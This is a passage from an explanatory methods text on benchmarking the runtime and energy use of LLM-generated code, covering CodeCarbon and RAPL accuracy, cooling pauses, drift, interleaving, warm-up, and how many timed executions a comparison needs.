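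No setting eliminated the differences between identical machines. When four identical servers ran the same program 20 times each, energy readings differed by up to 25%, both between servers and within a single one. The recommended settings reduced the variation within each server but often left the differences between servers in place. If one model's programs run on one server and another model's programs run on a second, identical server, these differences can bias the comparison, and more executions won't remove that bias. All programs in a comparison should therefore run on the same machine. The result then applies to that machine, and testing whether the ranking holds elsewhere requires a second one.

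### Rented machines

Ashraf and colleagues ran all programs on a Google Cloud virtual machine, a computer defined in software that usually runs on part of a larger physical one. They chose a type with dedicated processor cores and stable performance, and used the same virtual settings for every program. Dedicated cores prevent other customers from taking processor time during a measurement, an advantage over the cheapest rented machines.

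But the provider controls most of the settings in the table above. A customer can pin a program to a virtual processor, but usually can't choose the physical core behind it or disable the physical chip's idle states. Other customers may still compete for memory bandwidth, shared cache and the chip's power budget. After a restart, the provider may place the virtual machine on different hardware, even if the virtual settings stay the same.

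One solution is to rent a whole physical server, as Ournani and colleagues did through the research platform Grid'5000. If that is too expensive, a virtual machine can still support a comparison as long as uncontrolled conditions affect all programs alike, which depends on the order in which they run.

### What energy tools measure

Intel processors contain energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (Diamond and Stoico, 2026) explains that the chip keeps running totals of the energy used by the whole processor, its cores and the attached memory, and updates them about once per millisecond. A tool reads a total before and after a program runs and takes the difference.

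This method measures very short programs poorly. A program that takes six milliseconds spans only about six updates, so the mismatch between its start and the nearest update can shift the result by up to a sixth, as can the mismatch at its end. A program that takes six microseconds will usually finish before the total changes at all. Running the program thousands of times in a loop, within a single reading, solves this. The counter also includes whatever else the chip does during that time.

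CodeCarbon, the library in the running example, reads these counters at intervals where they are available. According to its documentation, it uses the total for the whole processor by default, but it can instead approximate the energy used by a single process from that process's share of processor time.

Reading the counters takes time and energy too. Diamond and Stoico ran six scientific programs 15 times each with seven measuring tools and without any, in random order, on one small Intel computer. With every tool set to take 1,000 readings per second, CodeCarbon slowed the programs by 5% to 47%. A simple tool they wrote added less than 3%, mainly because it opened its output file once and left all calculations for later.

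They had to modify CodeCarbon to reach that rate, since it normally accepts only whole seconds between readings, and they note that the overhead is typically negligible at about one reading per second. It still matters for fine-grained measurements, because an overhead of 5% for one program and 47% for another does not cancel when the two are compared.

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) checked the accuracy of the energy figures against a meter at the wall socket. A camera recorded the meter's display while a workstation ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, three times each. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the general pattern but were consistently 20% to 30% too low. The often-quoted error of up to 40% in either direction applies to a simpler method that multiplies runtime by the processor's rated power.

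CodeCarbon reads lower than a wall meter partly because the meter includes the power supply, the fans and the rest of the computer. A constant shortfall of 25% would cancel in the ratio between two programs' readings. Variation in the shortfall is more of a concern, because if a tool reads 20% low for one workload and 30% low for another, two workloads with the same true consumption will appear 14% apart. Two Python solutions to the same exercise are much more alike than Fischer's models were, so their shortfalls should differ less, but nobody has measured the difference.

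Fischer also reports errors that were usually more than ten times larger when the image classifiers ran on the main processor instead of the graphics processor. These are absolute errors for a fixed number of images. The main processor usually takes longer and uses more energy for the same images, so the relative errors may differ much less.

### A power check on the running example

Dividing energy by time gives power, so it can be used to check whether a table's energy and runtime columns can describe the same thing. In Ashraf and colleagues' study, the human-written solutions used an average of 1.7122 milliwatt-hours (6.16 joules) and had an average runtime of 0.00606. The paper gives runtime in milliseconds, which would mean the programs drew about a million watts. If the unit is actually seconds, they drew about 1,000 watts, which is still more than most entire servers use.

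The runtimes are probably in seconds, because the standard functions of Python's time module return seconds. The table offers some support for this, although its points scatter widely (correlation 0.48). A straight line fitted to the 16 pairs of average runtime and energy rises by about 8 joules per unit of runtime. If the unit is seconds, that is 8 watts, which is plausible for one busy core, whereas milliseconds would imply 8,000 watts.

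Even if the times are in seconds, the energy reading must cover far more than the code. The tracker may have been running while Python started and loaded its libraries, and the reading may include the tracker's own startup and shutdown. The paper doesn't describe where in the script measurement begins and ends. If the machine drew P watts throughout, the code accounts for about P/1,000 of the reading, or 10% at 100 watts and 2% at 20 watts.

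It is also unclear whether the reading comes from a counter at all. Cloud providers often hide the processor's energy counters from virtual machines, and Ashraf and colleagues do not say whether theirs were available. Older documentation from CodeCarbon states that on Linux the tool tracks processor energy only if the counter files exist. The current documentation describes what happens otherwise. CodeCarbon estimates power from the processor's rated power and how busy it is, using

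rated power × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³),

where load runs from 0 to 1. If the software library that reports the load is missing, it assumes constant power. The version used in 2025 may have worked differently.

For small programs, this formula makes the energy estimate essentially the elapsed time multiplied by a constant. The machine type in the study has eight virtual processors, so a program that keeps one of them busy produces a load of 1/8. The cube of that load is about 0.002, which gives an estimated power of 10.2% of the rated power, compared with 10% for an idle machine. A column computed this way would add almost nothing to a runtime column, and it could not show that one program draws less power than another.

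In either case, the large fixed part of the reading explains why all the energy values lie within about 0.2% of each other, even though the runtimes differ by up to 19%. The similar values therefore don't show that the programs use nearly the same energy. Qwen2.5-Coder's saving is 0.06% of the whole reading, but if the code accounts for only 2% of the reading, the saving is 3% of the code's own energy. It could be proportionally larger than the paper suggests.

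The evidence for it is also weaker. A 0.06% change in Python's startup time would produce the same difference. Changes in the fixed part between sessions might also explain some of the 18% gap between this baseline and the one in the group's earlier study.

Researchers can estimate the fixed part by measuring an empty program in the same way, then subtract that estimate from each reading. Subtraction doesn't remove the variation in the fixed part, which is another reason to run short programs in a loop, so that the code accounts for most of the reading.

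### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Processors can also count the instructions a program executes, and these counts hardly change from run to run. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, ran each program five times. Runtimes varied by 12% on average and instruction counts by 0.03%. They attribute most of the runtime variation to reading input, since many of their tests involved large files.

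In *COFFE*, a benchmark for the efficiency of generated code, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found an even greater contrast between runtimes and instruction counts. They ran human-written solutions 12 times and dropped the highest and lowest values. The remaining runtimes varied by 2.4% to 5.7%, depending on the source of the problems, and the instruction counts by 0.003% to 0.005%. The instruction counts varied so little that a single run is enough to detect a 0.1% difference in them.

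Whether that number is the right thing to compare depends on how it relates to runtime. A program's processor time can be written as

instructions × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle.

Cycles per instruction depends partly on the program, although Peng and colleagues argue that only the number of instructions does and that the other two factors depend on the machine. For example, adding up a large table of numbers row by row or column by column takes about the same number of instructions, but one order can be several times slower if the processor keeps waiting for data from memory. In a more extreme example from Mytkowicz and colleagues, the smallest test program was a loop that always executed the same additions, yet changing the environment size frequently changed its runtime by about a third. An instruction count would have avoided that bias, but only because it does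 not measure how long the instructions take.

Parallel programs are another exception. Splitting a calculation across four cores can cut the runtime to nearly a quarter while slightly increasing the total number of instructions. Waiting for a disk or a network lengthens the runtime but adds almost no instructions. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, reading input made the runtimes noisy, but it was also a real part of how long the programs took.

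Peng and colleagues report correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between instruction counts and runtimes, which suggests that the counts can identify large differences in runtime. But when some programs run far longer than others, the correlation will be high even if the count often misorders programs whose runtimes are within 10% of each other. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that instruction counts can correctly order two similar solutions to the same task, which is the comparison most studies of prompts make.

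For short, single-threaded programs that mostly calculate, such as typical LeetCode solutions, instruction counts are a good measure of how much work the code does. They are best reported alongside runtimes. If the two disagree, memory access or waiting is a likely reason and worth investigating. Instruction counts do not measure energy, and their stability does not reduce the variation between tasks or between generations. Like CodeCarbon's readings, they can include the Python interpreter's startup, and running an empty program can again help estimate how much it contributes.

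## Cooling intervals, warm-up and the order of runs

A processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which can affect later measurements in two ways. A warmer chip leaks more current, so it draws more power for the same work. A chip that reaches its temperature or power limit lowers its clock speed, so the same program takes longer. A program that runs right after heavy work can therefore look slower or less efficient than one that starts on a cool machine. A cooling interval is a pause between runs, meant to return the machine to the same thermal state each time.

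Researchers disagree about how closely processor temperature correlates with energy use. Ournani and colleagues cite one study that found a very tight correlation and another that found no close correlation among identical processors.

### How fast a processor cools

An object that is warmer than its surroundings loses heat at a rate roughly proportional to the difference. If a processor is H degrees above its resting temperature when a program ends, then after t seconds of rest it is still

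H × e^(−t/τ)

degrees above it. The time constant τ is the time it takes for the excess to fall to 37% of its starting value. Researchers can measure it by working the processor hard for several minutes, stopping, and logging its temperature sensor.

Suppose τ is 30 seconds. Then 85% of the excess heat remains after a 5-second pause, 14% after 60 seconds and 5% after 90 seconds. Real computers have several time constants, because the silicon cools in a fraction of a second while the heat sink and case can take minutes. A 5-second pause therefore removes the heat in the silicon but little of the heat in the heat sink and case.

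If pauses are much shorter than the time constant, the machine never returns to its resting temperature. It warms up over the first minute or two, then stays near a plateau that depends on the share of time it is busy. Suppose continuous work would raise the temperature by 20 degrees. A one-second program followed by a five-second pause keeps the processor busy 17% of the time, so the plateau is about 3 degrees above resting. A ten-second program with the same pause keeps it busy 67% of the time, so the plateau is about 13 degrees above resting. With a fixed pause, the machine therefore runs warmer for slower programs, which can exaggerate the difference between programs.

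In the running example, there is hardly any heat to remove. Ashraf and colleagues paused for five seconds between executions of programs that apparently ran for about six milliseconds. Under the same assumptions, one execution warms the processor by 0.004 degrees, and the plateau is about 0.02 degrees. Starting Python and the energy tracker adds more work, but even if that kept the processor busy for a second, the plateau would be only 3 degrees and nearly the same for every program. In their earlier study, they used the same pause and reported runtimes of 20 to 24 milliseconds, which is still too short for heating to matter.

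If a pause followed every execution, the 24,000 pauses took 33 hours, while the generated programs ran for less than two and a half minutes in total. Many other things about a rented machine can change in that time.

### Pauses in studies of generated code

Studies of generated code differ in how often they run each program and how long they wait between runs. *A Controlled Experiment on the Energy Efficiency of the Source Code* (Cursaru, Duits and colleagues, 2024) tested programs generated by the model Code Llama on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (Islam, Jonnala and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on 878 LeetCode problems.

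A protocol that the software researcher Luís Cruz published in 2021 is a common standard of comparison. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (Maquoi, Bechet and colleagues, 2026) calls it widely adopted, though Cruz is a co-author of that paper. Cruz recommends closing background programs, keeping the machine's settings fixed, warming up the processor, repeating each measurement 30 times, resting for about a minute between runs, shuffling the order of runs, monitoring the temperature and automating the process.

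The last column of the table applies the cooling model with a time constant of 30 seconds.

| Source | Runs per program | Pause | Excess heat left after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursaru and colleagues | 30 | 1 second | 97% |
| Islam and colleagues | 5 | 10 seconds | 72% |
| Ashraf and colleagues, both studies | 10 | 5 seconds | 85% |
| Rekhi and colleagues | 2 measurements of 30 (Python) or 40 (C++) runs each | 3 seconds between measurements | 90% |
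| Cruz's protocol | 30 | About 60 seconds | 14% |

A short pause between runs is a problem only if the programs produce enough heat to affect later runs. Cursaru and colleagues list their one-second pause as a threat to validity because heat could build up over many runs. But the highest average energy they report for any program is 435 millijoules per run, enough to warm a gram of water by a tenth of a degree Celsius. Collecting the data also took 36 hours for at most 1,890 executions, or more than a minute each, so the board probably rested for much longer than one second between runs.

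Rekhi and colleagues run each program 30 or 40 times in a row so that each energy reading covers more than a second. They pause only between these blocks of runs.

Following Cruz's protocol exactly would be impractical for the running example, because with 30 runs of each of the 2,400 programs, the one-minute rests alone would take 50 days. The advice makes more sense for programs that run long enough to heat the machine. Even the tool from Maquoi and colleagues, which measures the energy use of whole test suites for successive versions of Java projects, pauses only when the processor is too hot, rather than for a fixed minute after each run.

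### A direct test of pauses and reboots

Ournani and colleagues tested whether pauses make energy readings more consistent. They ran their three test programs on four identical servers, with 100 iterations in each of three modes. In one mode the iterations followed each other directly, in another the script slept for 60 seconds between them, and in the third the machine rebooted after each one.

The pauses made little difference. With every core busy, the standard deviation was about 125 millijoules with or without sleep. With rebooting, it rose to 322 millijoules because of many outliers. A warm-up period after each reboot did not prevent the outliers. At lower loads, the three modes had similar standard deviations, at 242 to 291 millijoules with a single process and 70 to 80 with half the machine busy.

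The larger spread with reboots may expose a bias that the other modes hide, rather than mean that reboots make measurements worse. A reboot changes conditions that otherwise stay fixed for a whole session, such as where the operating system places things in memory. In Kalibera and Jones's terms, it turns uncontrolled variables into random ones. Ournani and colleagues did not test whether this explains their outliers.

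Their experiment compares the spread of the readings in each mode but not the averages. If a warm processor used 3% more energy in every iteration, this would raise the average but hardly change the standard deviation. They also ran ten warm-up iterations before each experiment, so the back-to-back mode mostly measured a processor that was already warm. A study that starts cold and runs each program only ten times could show a trend that this experiment would not have detected.

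Ournani and colleagues used servers with strong cooling in a data center. Laptops remove heat less effectively. In *AI-Powered, But Power-Hungry?*, Solovyeva, Weidmann and Castor (2025) ran the tests for each program ten times in sequence on two laptops, one of them a fanless MacBook Air. Pauses could matter more there, especially since the tests included the largest inputs the problems allow. Ournani and colleagues' results also don't cover graphics processors, which can draw several hundred watts and heat up quickly.

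### How idling adds variation

An idle machine's energy use is less predictable than a busy one's. Ournani and colleagues compared servers running a single process with the same servers idle for the same length of time. The busy servers used 8,746 millijoules on average with a standard deviation of 249, and the idle ones used 3,927 with a standard deviation of 597. The standard deviation was therefore 3% of the mean when busy and 15% when idle, probably because idle cores switch in and out of low-power states.

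A pause puts the processor into this less predictable condition just before the next measurement. A program that runs for several seconds spends only a small part of its runtime in that condition, but a six-millisecond program may spend much of its runtime on a processor that is still raising its clock speed. Pauses could therefore make very short measurements noisier. The sleep experiment showed no such effect, but its programs ran for much longer.

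Idle variation also affects studies that subtract the machine's idle consumption from each reading. Islam and colleagues estimated idle consumption over 30 seconds before running any programs, and Rekhi and colleagues over 3 seconds before each measurement. In Ournani and colleagues' data, subtracting one idle reading from one busy reading would leave 4,819 millijoules. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(249² + 597²), or 647 millijoules, raising the relative variation from 3% to 13%.

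A longer idle measurement reduces this error. If researchers estimate idle power only once and use it for all programs, any remaining error biases every result. The bias grows with runtime, so it cancels only between programs that take equally long. Ournani and colleagues advise against using idle readings to isolate a program's energy use at all, because the operating system and the processor behave differently once a program is running.

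### Alternatives to a fixed pause

Researchers can wait until the machine cools to a set temperature instead of waiting a fixed time, so each pause lasts only as long as necessary. Maquoi and colleagues set an upper limit and record the temperature before and after each measurement, so they can check later whether warm starts went with higher measured values. An upper limit alone still allows runs to start at different temperatures below it. A narrow range is stricter, but the sensor measures the silicon, which cools faster than the heat sink, so two runs can start at the same sensor temperature and still warm up differently. Rented virtual machines often don't provide access to the sensor.

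Another option is to keep the machine warm. With a time constant of 30 seconds, a processor gets 95% of the way to its final temperature after 90 seconds of steady work. Researchers can discard the measurements from that period and then run everything without pauses. This is faster than letting the machine cool between runs and closer to how busy servers operate. However, programs that draw more power heat the processor more, and some of that heat remains when the next program starts. The effect of a program's own heat arguably belongs in its results, but the effect of heat left by the previous program does not belong there.

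Researchers can check whether the machine has changed by timing a reference program before and after a session. If the program has become 2% slower, they can repeat the session or correct for the change. In the running example, the human-written solutions could serve as the reference. However, if single runs have a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the check can't reliably detect a 2% change. The check also misses disturbances that begin and end within the session.

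Maquoi and colleagues use a related check before they start measuring. They take five warm-up readings and then 30 more, and stop if any of the 30 is too far from the first five. The distance is

0.6745 × (reading − median) / MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the first five readings from their own median. The limit is 3.5. If the first five readings are 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104 joules, the median is 102 and the MAD is 1, so the check accepts anything between 96.8 and 107.2 joules. It catches sudden disturbances, but a slow drift of 4% would pass.

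### Drift and interleaving

None of these methods protects against every slow change in a machine. The room may warm up during the day, a background update may start, or another customer may begin using the same physical server. Interleaving means alternating or shuffling the programs' runs so that such changes affect all the programs alike, whatever the cause.

Suppose programs A and B are equally fast, but the machine slows down a little with each run, so that run k takes 100 + 0.1k milliseconds. A researcher runs each program ten times.

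| Order of the 20 runs | Mean of A (ms) | Mean of B (ms) | Apparent difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 100.55 | 101.55 | 1.00 |
| A, B, A, B, and so on | 101.00 | 101.10 | 0.10 |
| A, B, B, A, repeated five times | 101.05 | 101.05 | 0.00 |

With the first order, B looks 1% slower only because it ran second. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, so the difference looks statistically significant. Adding runs increases the error, because B then starts even later. With 100 runs of each program, the apparent difference is 10 milliseconds.

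Discarding extreme values doesn't help either. In *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions*, de Medeiros, Nogueira and Quezado (2024) run each contest program ten times per input and drop the executions with the highest and lowest energy use. This protects against occasional outliers, but in the example, dropping the slowest and fastest run of each program leaves the difference at exactly 1 millisecond.

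Simple alternation reduces the error to a tenth, and the mirrored order A, B, B, A removes a linear drift completely. But a fixed pattern can coincide with a disturbance that recurs at the same interval. In simple alternation, B also always follows A, so heat or data left in memory by A affects only B. A random order avoids both problems. Shuffling all 20 runs typically leaves a difference of about 0.26 milliseconds in either direction. It is better to run both programs once per round in random order, which reduces the typical difference to 0.03 milliseconds. The researcher then compares the programs within each round, so that drift between rounds cancels.

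The running example has 17 programs per task, 16 generated and one written by a human. Ashraf and colleagues could have run all 17 in random order, then repeated this nine times. That would take no more executions or pauses than running each program ten times in a row, and each task would finish in about a quarter of an hour. They don't report the order they used. If they tested one model after another, each model's 6,000 executions took more than eight hours, and the first and last models ran about a day apart. The headline saving of 0.06% would then mean little unless the machine's readings stayed stable to within a few hundredths of a percent over that time.

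Among the studies in the table of pauses, Islam and colleagues' stands out for running its five repetitions in random order. Interleaving the runs would also have helped Cappendijk and colleagues, whose near-identical programs differed by 3% to 5% in energy use between batches.

### A drift that was not caused by heat

*From Roofline to Ruggedness* (Chatterjee, 2026) found a large drift on an Intel graphics card that cooling intervals would probably not have fixed. The study measured how fast the card multiplies matrices for 32,768 combinations of the dimensions M, N and K. One supporting test timed how long the card takes to read the first matrix, whose size depends on M and K but not on N.

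The test went through the combinations in order, in blocks of 1,024 measurements with the same M. Within each block, the reading time drifted by 43%, and the drift started over when M changed. Since N also changed in a regular order, the drift looked like an effect of N, with a correlation of −0.66 between N and the reading time. After Chatterjee shuffled all 32,768 combinations and added five warm-up runs, the correlation shrank to −0.005.

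Chatterjee rules out heat and clock speed because consecutive measurements were only weakly correlated, at 0.17. The direction of the drift is better evidence, because reads became faster during each block, whereas a card that is heating up should stay the same or slow down. Chatterjee attributes the speedup to the card gradually storing more of the address information it needs to find data in memory. A long pause would not have sped up that process.

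Shuffling normally turns a drift into random scatter without removing it. Here the scatter also shrank, from a coefficient of variation of 26% to a median of 4.2%, so the warm-up runs or the different sequence of memory requests had probably removed most of the drift. The study therefore supports both warming up and shuffling, but it can't show how much each contributed.

### Programs that warm up

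Programs, like machines, can need warming up. The first run often loads files from disk that are already in memory for later runs. If the first of ten runs takes 50% longer than the others, it raises the average by 5%, which is more than half of the largest runtime reduction in the running example. Running each program once before the measured runs, and discarding that first result, avoids this.

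The effect can be much larger in languages such as Java and JavaScript, which usually rely on just-in-time compilation. A program runs slowly at first, while the compiler identifies the parts that run most often and translates them into fast machine code. Researchers who want to measure the final speed commonly repeat the work many times within one process and discard the early iterations.

Discarding warm-up iterations assumes that the program eventually settles at its highest speed. Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*. They ran small, widely used benchmarks on several language systems, with 2,000 iterations in each of 30 separate processes, and used a statistical method to find the points where the speed changed. On any of their three machines, at most 43.5% of the combinations of benchmark and language system consistently reached a steady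 state of peak performance. Some programs became slower over time, some never settled, and some behaved differently from one process to the next. Discarding a fixed number of iterations therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest represent a program's final speed. Plotting the time of each iteration shows whether the program settled.

Whether to discard the warm-up depends on how people will use the program. A server that runs for weeks spends almost all its time warmed up, but a short script exits before warm-up ends, so the slow start is part of its normal performance. Maquoi and colleagues measure the whole command that runs a Java project's tests, including compilation during the run. This suits a comparison of how much energy the tests use, but it could miss a difference that appears only after hours of operation. The running example uses the standard Python 3.12 interpreter, which has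 no just-in-time compiler, so Ashraf and colleagues did not have to make this choice. Anyone repeating their study in Java would have to.

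## How many timed executions are enough

How many times researchers need to time a program depends on how much its timings vary and how small a difference they want to detect, so ten executions can be enough for one comparison and too few for another. The calculations below treat the generated programs as fixed, because researchers would need to generate new ones to learn whether a model would write such programs again.

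### Calculating the number

If a program's timings have a coefficient of variation CV, the 95% confidence interval for its mean runtime after n executions reaches about 1.96 × CV/√n to either side, as a share of the mean. Researchers who want a relative half-width r therefore need

n = (1.96 × CV / r)².

With a CV of 5%, an interval of ±2% requires 24 executions and one of ±1% requires 96. For small samples the formula gives too few executions, such as 4 for ±5% when about 7 are needed. It works well for larger samples. Kalibera and Jones found a CV of 30% between starts of lusearch9. With that CV, the formula gives 141 starts for ±5%, close to their own figure of 139.

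Comparing two programs takes more executions, because both averages are uncertain. The standard error of the relative difference between two averages of n executions is about CV × √(2/n). A standard test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold (a statistical power of 80%), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives the number of executions per program needed to detect a relative difference d:

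n = 15.7 × (CV / d)².

| CV of the timings | 10% difference | 5% difference | 2% difference | 1% difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | under 10 | under 10 | 16 | 63 |
| 5% | under 10 | 16 | 98 | 392 |
| 12% | 23 | 90 | 565 | 2,261 |

Peng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured CVs between 2.4% and 12%, so all three rows are realistic.

Researchers who only want to know whether a new program is faster can use a one-sided test, which lowers the constant from 15.7 to 12.4. Melis (2026) recommends one-sided bounds in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* because choosing the faster program requires only the sign of the difference.

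In the running example, Ashraf and colleagues executed each program ten times. If the CV is 5%, that is enough to detect a difference of about 6% between two individual programs. Each average in their table covers 1,500 executions, enough at that CV to detect a difference of about 0.5% between two sets of 150 programs. To detect the headline energy saving of 0.06%, the CV of the energy readings would have to be below 0.6%.

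### Executions that are not independent

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that a slow execution doesn't make the next one more likely to be slow. If neighboring timings have a correlation ρ that decays geometrically with distance, n executions give only about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 executions are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Drift is worse because its effect on a comparison may not shrink at all with more executions, unless the researcher interleaves the programs.

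Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, repeatedly took 10,000 timings of four small programs and averaged each set. One program had skewed averages with outliers, another had averages in two separate clusters, a third had averages that drifted upward, and the fourth had both clusters and drift. Independent timings would instead have produced averages that followed a bell curve and varied only a hundredth as much as single timings.

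Kalibera and Jones check for dependence by plotting each timing against the one before it, then again with the timings shuffled. If a pattern appears only in the real order, the timings are dependent. They ran programs from the DaCapo suite for 300 iterations in each of three starts, and only a little over half of the programs settled into independent timings. For the rest, the choice of iterations could change the result by tens of percent, so they recommend taking the same iteration from every start.

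Melis argues that, without strong assumptions about how a machine's state changes, no number of repetitions gives an unbiased estimate of a program's absolute runtime. For example, the room may stay warmer or colder than usual throughout an experiment. Melis therefore recommends comparing programs only within one experiment, where such a bias can cancel. A benchmarking guide from the French research institute Inria (2026) also advises against comparing timings from different sessions, since a laptop might, for example, have been left unplugged the day before.

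### The rule of 30

Many studies time each program 30 times. Le, Xu and colleagues write in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) that performance engineers commonly recommend at least 30 executions. They cite Arcuri and Briand's *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (2011).

Arcuri and Briand advise researchers to do at least 1,000 runs, and to explain why if they do fewer. They don't recommend 30, which they describe as a rule of thumb for how many values a t-test needs when the data are not normally distributed. They trace the rule to behavioral science and know of no evidence that it works for the algorithms they study.

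Arcuri and Briand's advice to do 1,000 runs doesn't apply to timing either, because it is meant for algorithms that make random choices, such as tools that try random inputs until a program fails. In their example, one run finds a failure after 24 inputs and another after 274. Repeated timings of one fixed program usually vary much less.

The rule of 30 concerns the shape of the data, not how small a difference a study can detect. With 30 executions per program, the comparison formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.72 × CV, or 3.6% if the CV is 5%. At that CV, 30 executions are far more than necessary if one program is twice as fast as the other, but if it is 1% faster, they will produce a significant result only about one time in eight.

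### Mean, median and minimum

Timings usually have a long tail of slow values. easyperf's *Comparing performance measurements* (2019) explains that a program needs a fixed time for its own work, plus any time it spends waiting, such as while the operating system runs something else. If nine executions take 100 milliseconds and the tenth takes 150, the mean is 105, while the median and the minimum are both 100.

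The median has a simple confidence interval that works for a distribution of any shape. Each independent execution has a 50% chance of falling below the true median. The range from the lowest to the highest of n timings misses the median only if all n fall on the same side, so it contains the median with probability

1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

The range from the lowest to the highest timing contains the median with 93.75% probability for five executions and 96.9% for six. With ten executions, as in the running example, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest timing contains it with 97.9% probability. Slow or rare cases need more executions. TriScale, a tool for planning experiments, calculates that five executions are enough for an upper bound on the median with 95% confidence, but that the same bound on the 90th percentile needs 29. These counts guarantee the confidence level, but the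 interval may still be wide, and they also assume that executions are independent.

The mean and the median can rank two programs differently. Suppose program A takes 100 milliseconds in nine out of ten executions and 300 in the tenth, while program B always takes 110. A has the lower median, but B has the lower mean, 110 against 120. Arcuri and Briand point out that common tests differ in the same way. The t-test compares means, while the Mann-Whitney test compares how often a run of one program is faster than a run of the other. With enough data, the t-test would favor B and the Mann-Whitney test would favor A. The mean matters for the total time or energy of many executions, and the median for the time of a typical one.

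Chen and Revels prefer the minimum. In their model, a measured runtime is

T = t₀ + X₁τ₁ + X₂τ₂ + …,

where t₀ is the undisturbed runtime, τ₁ is the length of one kind of delay, X₁ is how often it occurs, and so on. Delays can only add time, so the fastest execution is the closest to t₀. The mean settles at t₀ plus the average delay, however many executions go into it. When they repeated sets of 10,000 timings of one program, the mean and the median jumped between two clusters from set to set, while the minimum stayed in one place.

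The method was developed for the automated tests of the Julia programming language, which include more than 1,300 benchmarks. These tests have caught dozens of serious slowdowns, defined as an increase of at least 30% in the minimum execution time. The minimum works well for this purpose because the tests compare versions of the same deterministic code. However, the minimum depends on the number of executions. If each execution has a 10% chance of running without delay, the chance of getting at least one such execution is 65% with ten executions and 96% with 30. The programs in a comparison therefore need equal numbers of executions.

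The argument fails if a program does a different amount of work each time. *Minimum Times Tend to Mislead When Benchmarking* describes a program that searches for a word in a table whose order changes randomly at every start. Ten executions took between 0.080 and 0.501 seconds, mostly because the program checked more entries in some runs than in others. The fastest time reflects a lucky order, and no execution is closer to a "true" runtime than the others. Generated Python code can behave similarly, because Python by default changes the order of a set of strings between runs.

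The same article compares two ways of finding a random word in a list. Linear search checks the words one by one, and binary search repeatedly halves a sorted list. The minimum time was 0.009 seconds for linear search and 0.010 seconds for binary search, even though binary search was always fast and linear search was often far slower. *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?* accepts the minimum for a small program that runs largely the same way each time, but calls it potentially very misleading for anything larger.

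The minimum is also a poor choice for energy readings of short programs. The timing of the counter's updates can make a reading too low as easily as too high, so the lowest reading may be the one with the largest error.

### Intervals for a ratio of runtimes

Readers usually want to know how much faster one program is than another, so an interval for the ratio of the two runtimes is the most useful. In Kalibera and Jones's survey, 65 programming-language and systems papers reported a ratio of runtimes, but only three attempted an interval for it.

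They recommend a method that the statistician Edgar Fieller published in 1954. If the old program's mean is Y with an interval of ±h, and the new program's mean is Y′ with an interval of ±h′, the interval for Y′/Y runs between the two values of

[YY′ ± √((YY′)² − (Y² − h²)(Y′² − h′²))] / (Y² − h²).

Suppose the old program takes 100 ± 3 milliseconds and the new one 95 ± 3. The ratio is 0.95, with an interval from 0.909 to 0.992, so the new program is probably between 1% and 9% faster. When both intervals are narrow, a simpler formula gives almost the same interval, with a half-width equal to the ratio times √(e² + e′²), where e and e′ are the relative half-widths of the two single intervals, here 3% and 3.2%. For two similar programs, the interval for the ratio is about √2 times as wide as the interval for either one.

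In this example the two individual intervals, 97 to 103 and 92 to 98, overlap, yet the interval for the ratio excludes 1. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is therefore too strict a test for a difference. Kalibera and Jones note that, with two 95% intervals, this requirement reduces the probability of a false alarm from 5% to less than 1%.

This form of Fieller's formula treats the two programs' timings as independent. To keep the benefit of interleaving the programs in rounds, researchers can calculate the logarithm of the ratio of the two timings in each round, build an ordinary confidence interval for the mean of these logarithms, and convert its ends back into ratios.

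An interval for the ratio also keeps readers from mistaking a statistically significant difference for a large one. With enough executions, almost any two programs differ significantly, even if the difference is 0.1% and nobody would notice it.

### Pilots and stopping rules

The formulas require a CV, which researchers can estimate from a pilot. Kalibera and Jones suggest 20 repetitions in the pilot, or 30 if possible. They intend these numbers only for estimating the variation, and the main experiment may need more or fewer. On one machine, an interval of ±1% required 5 starts for some DaCapo programs, 311 for another and more than 1,000 for lusearch9.

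A smaller pilot can estimate the variance badly. For normally distributed timings, the true variance is likely to be between 0.6 and 2.1 times the estimate from 20 executions, but between 0.4 and 8.3 times the estimate from five. The necessary number of executions is proportional to the variance, so a pilot of five could underestimate that number eightfold. Kalibera and Jones calculate the final interval only from the main experiment, so a misleading pilot wastes time or leaves the interval too wide, but doesn't make the interval invalid.

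A separate pilot for each of the 2,400 programs in the running example would be excessive. Researchers could time each program in a random sample 20 times and base the number of timed executions on the noisier programs.

Kalibera and Jones also allow researchers to keep adding executions until the interval is narrow enough. The researcher should set the desired width in advance. They should also set a minimum number of executions, because the first few timings can agree by chance. This rule doesn't favor either program, since the width of the interval doesn't depend on which one is ahead.

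Stopping as soon as a difference looks significant makes false alarms more likely. If two programs are equally fast and a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after every ten executions of each, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after 100. It approaches 100% as testing continues.

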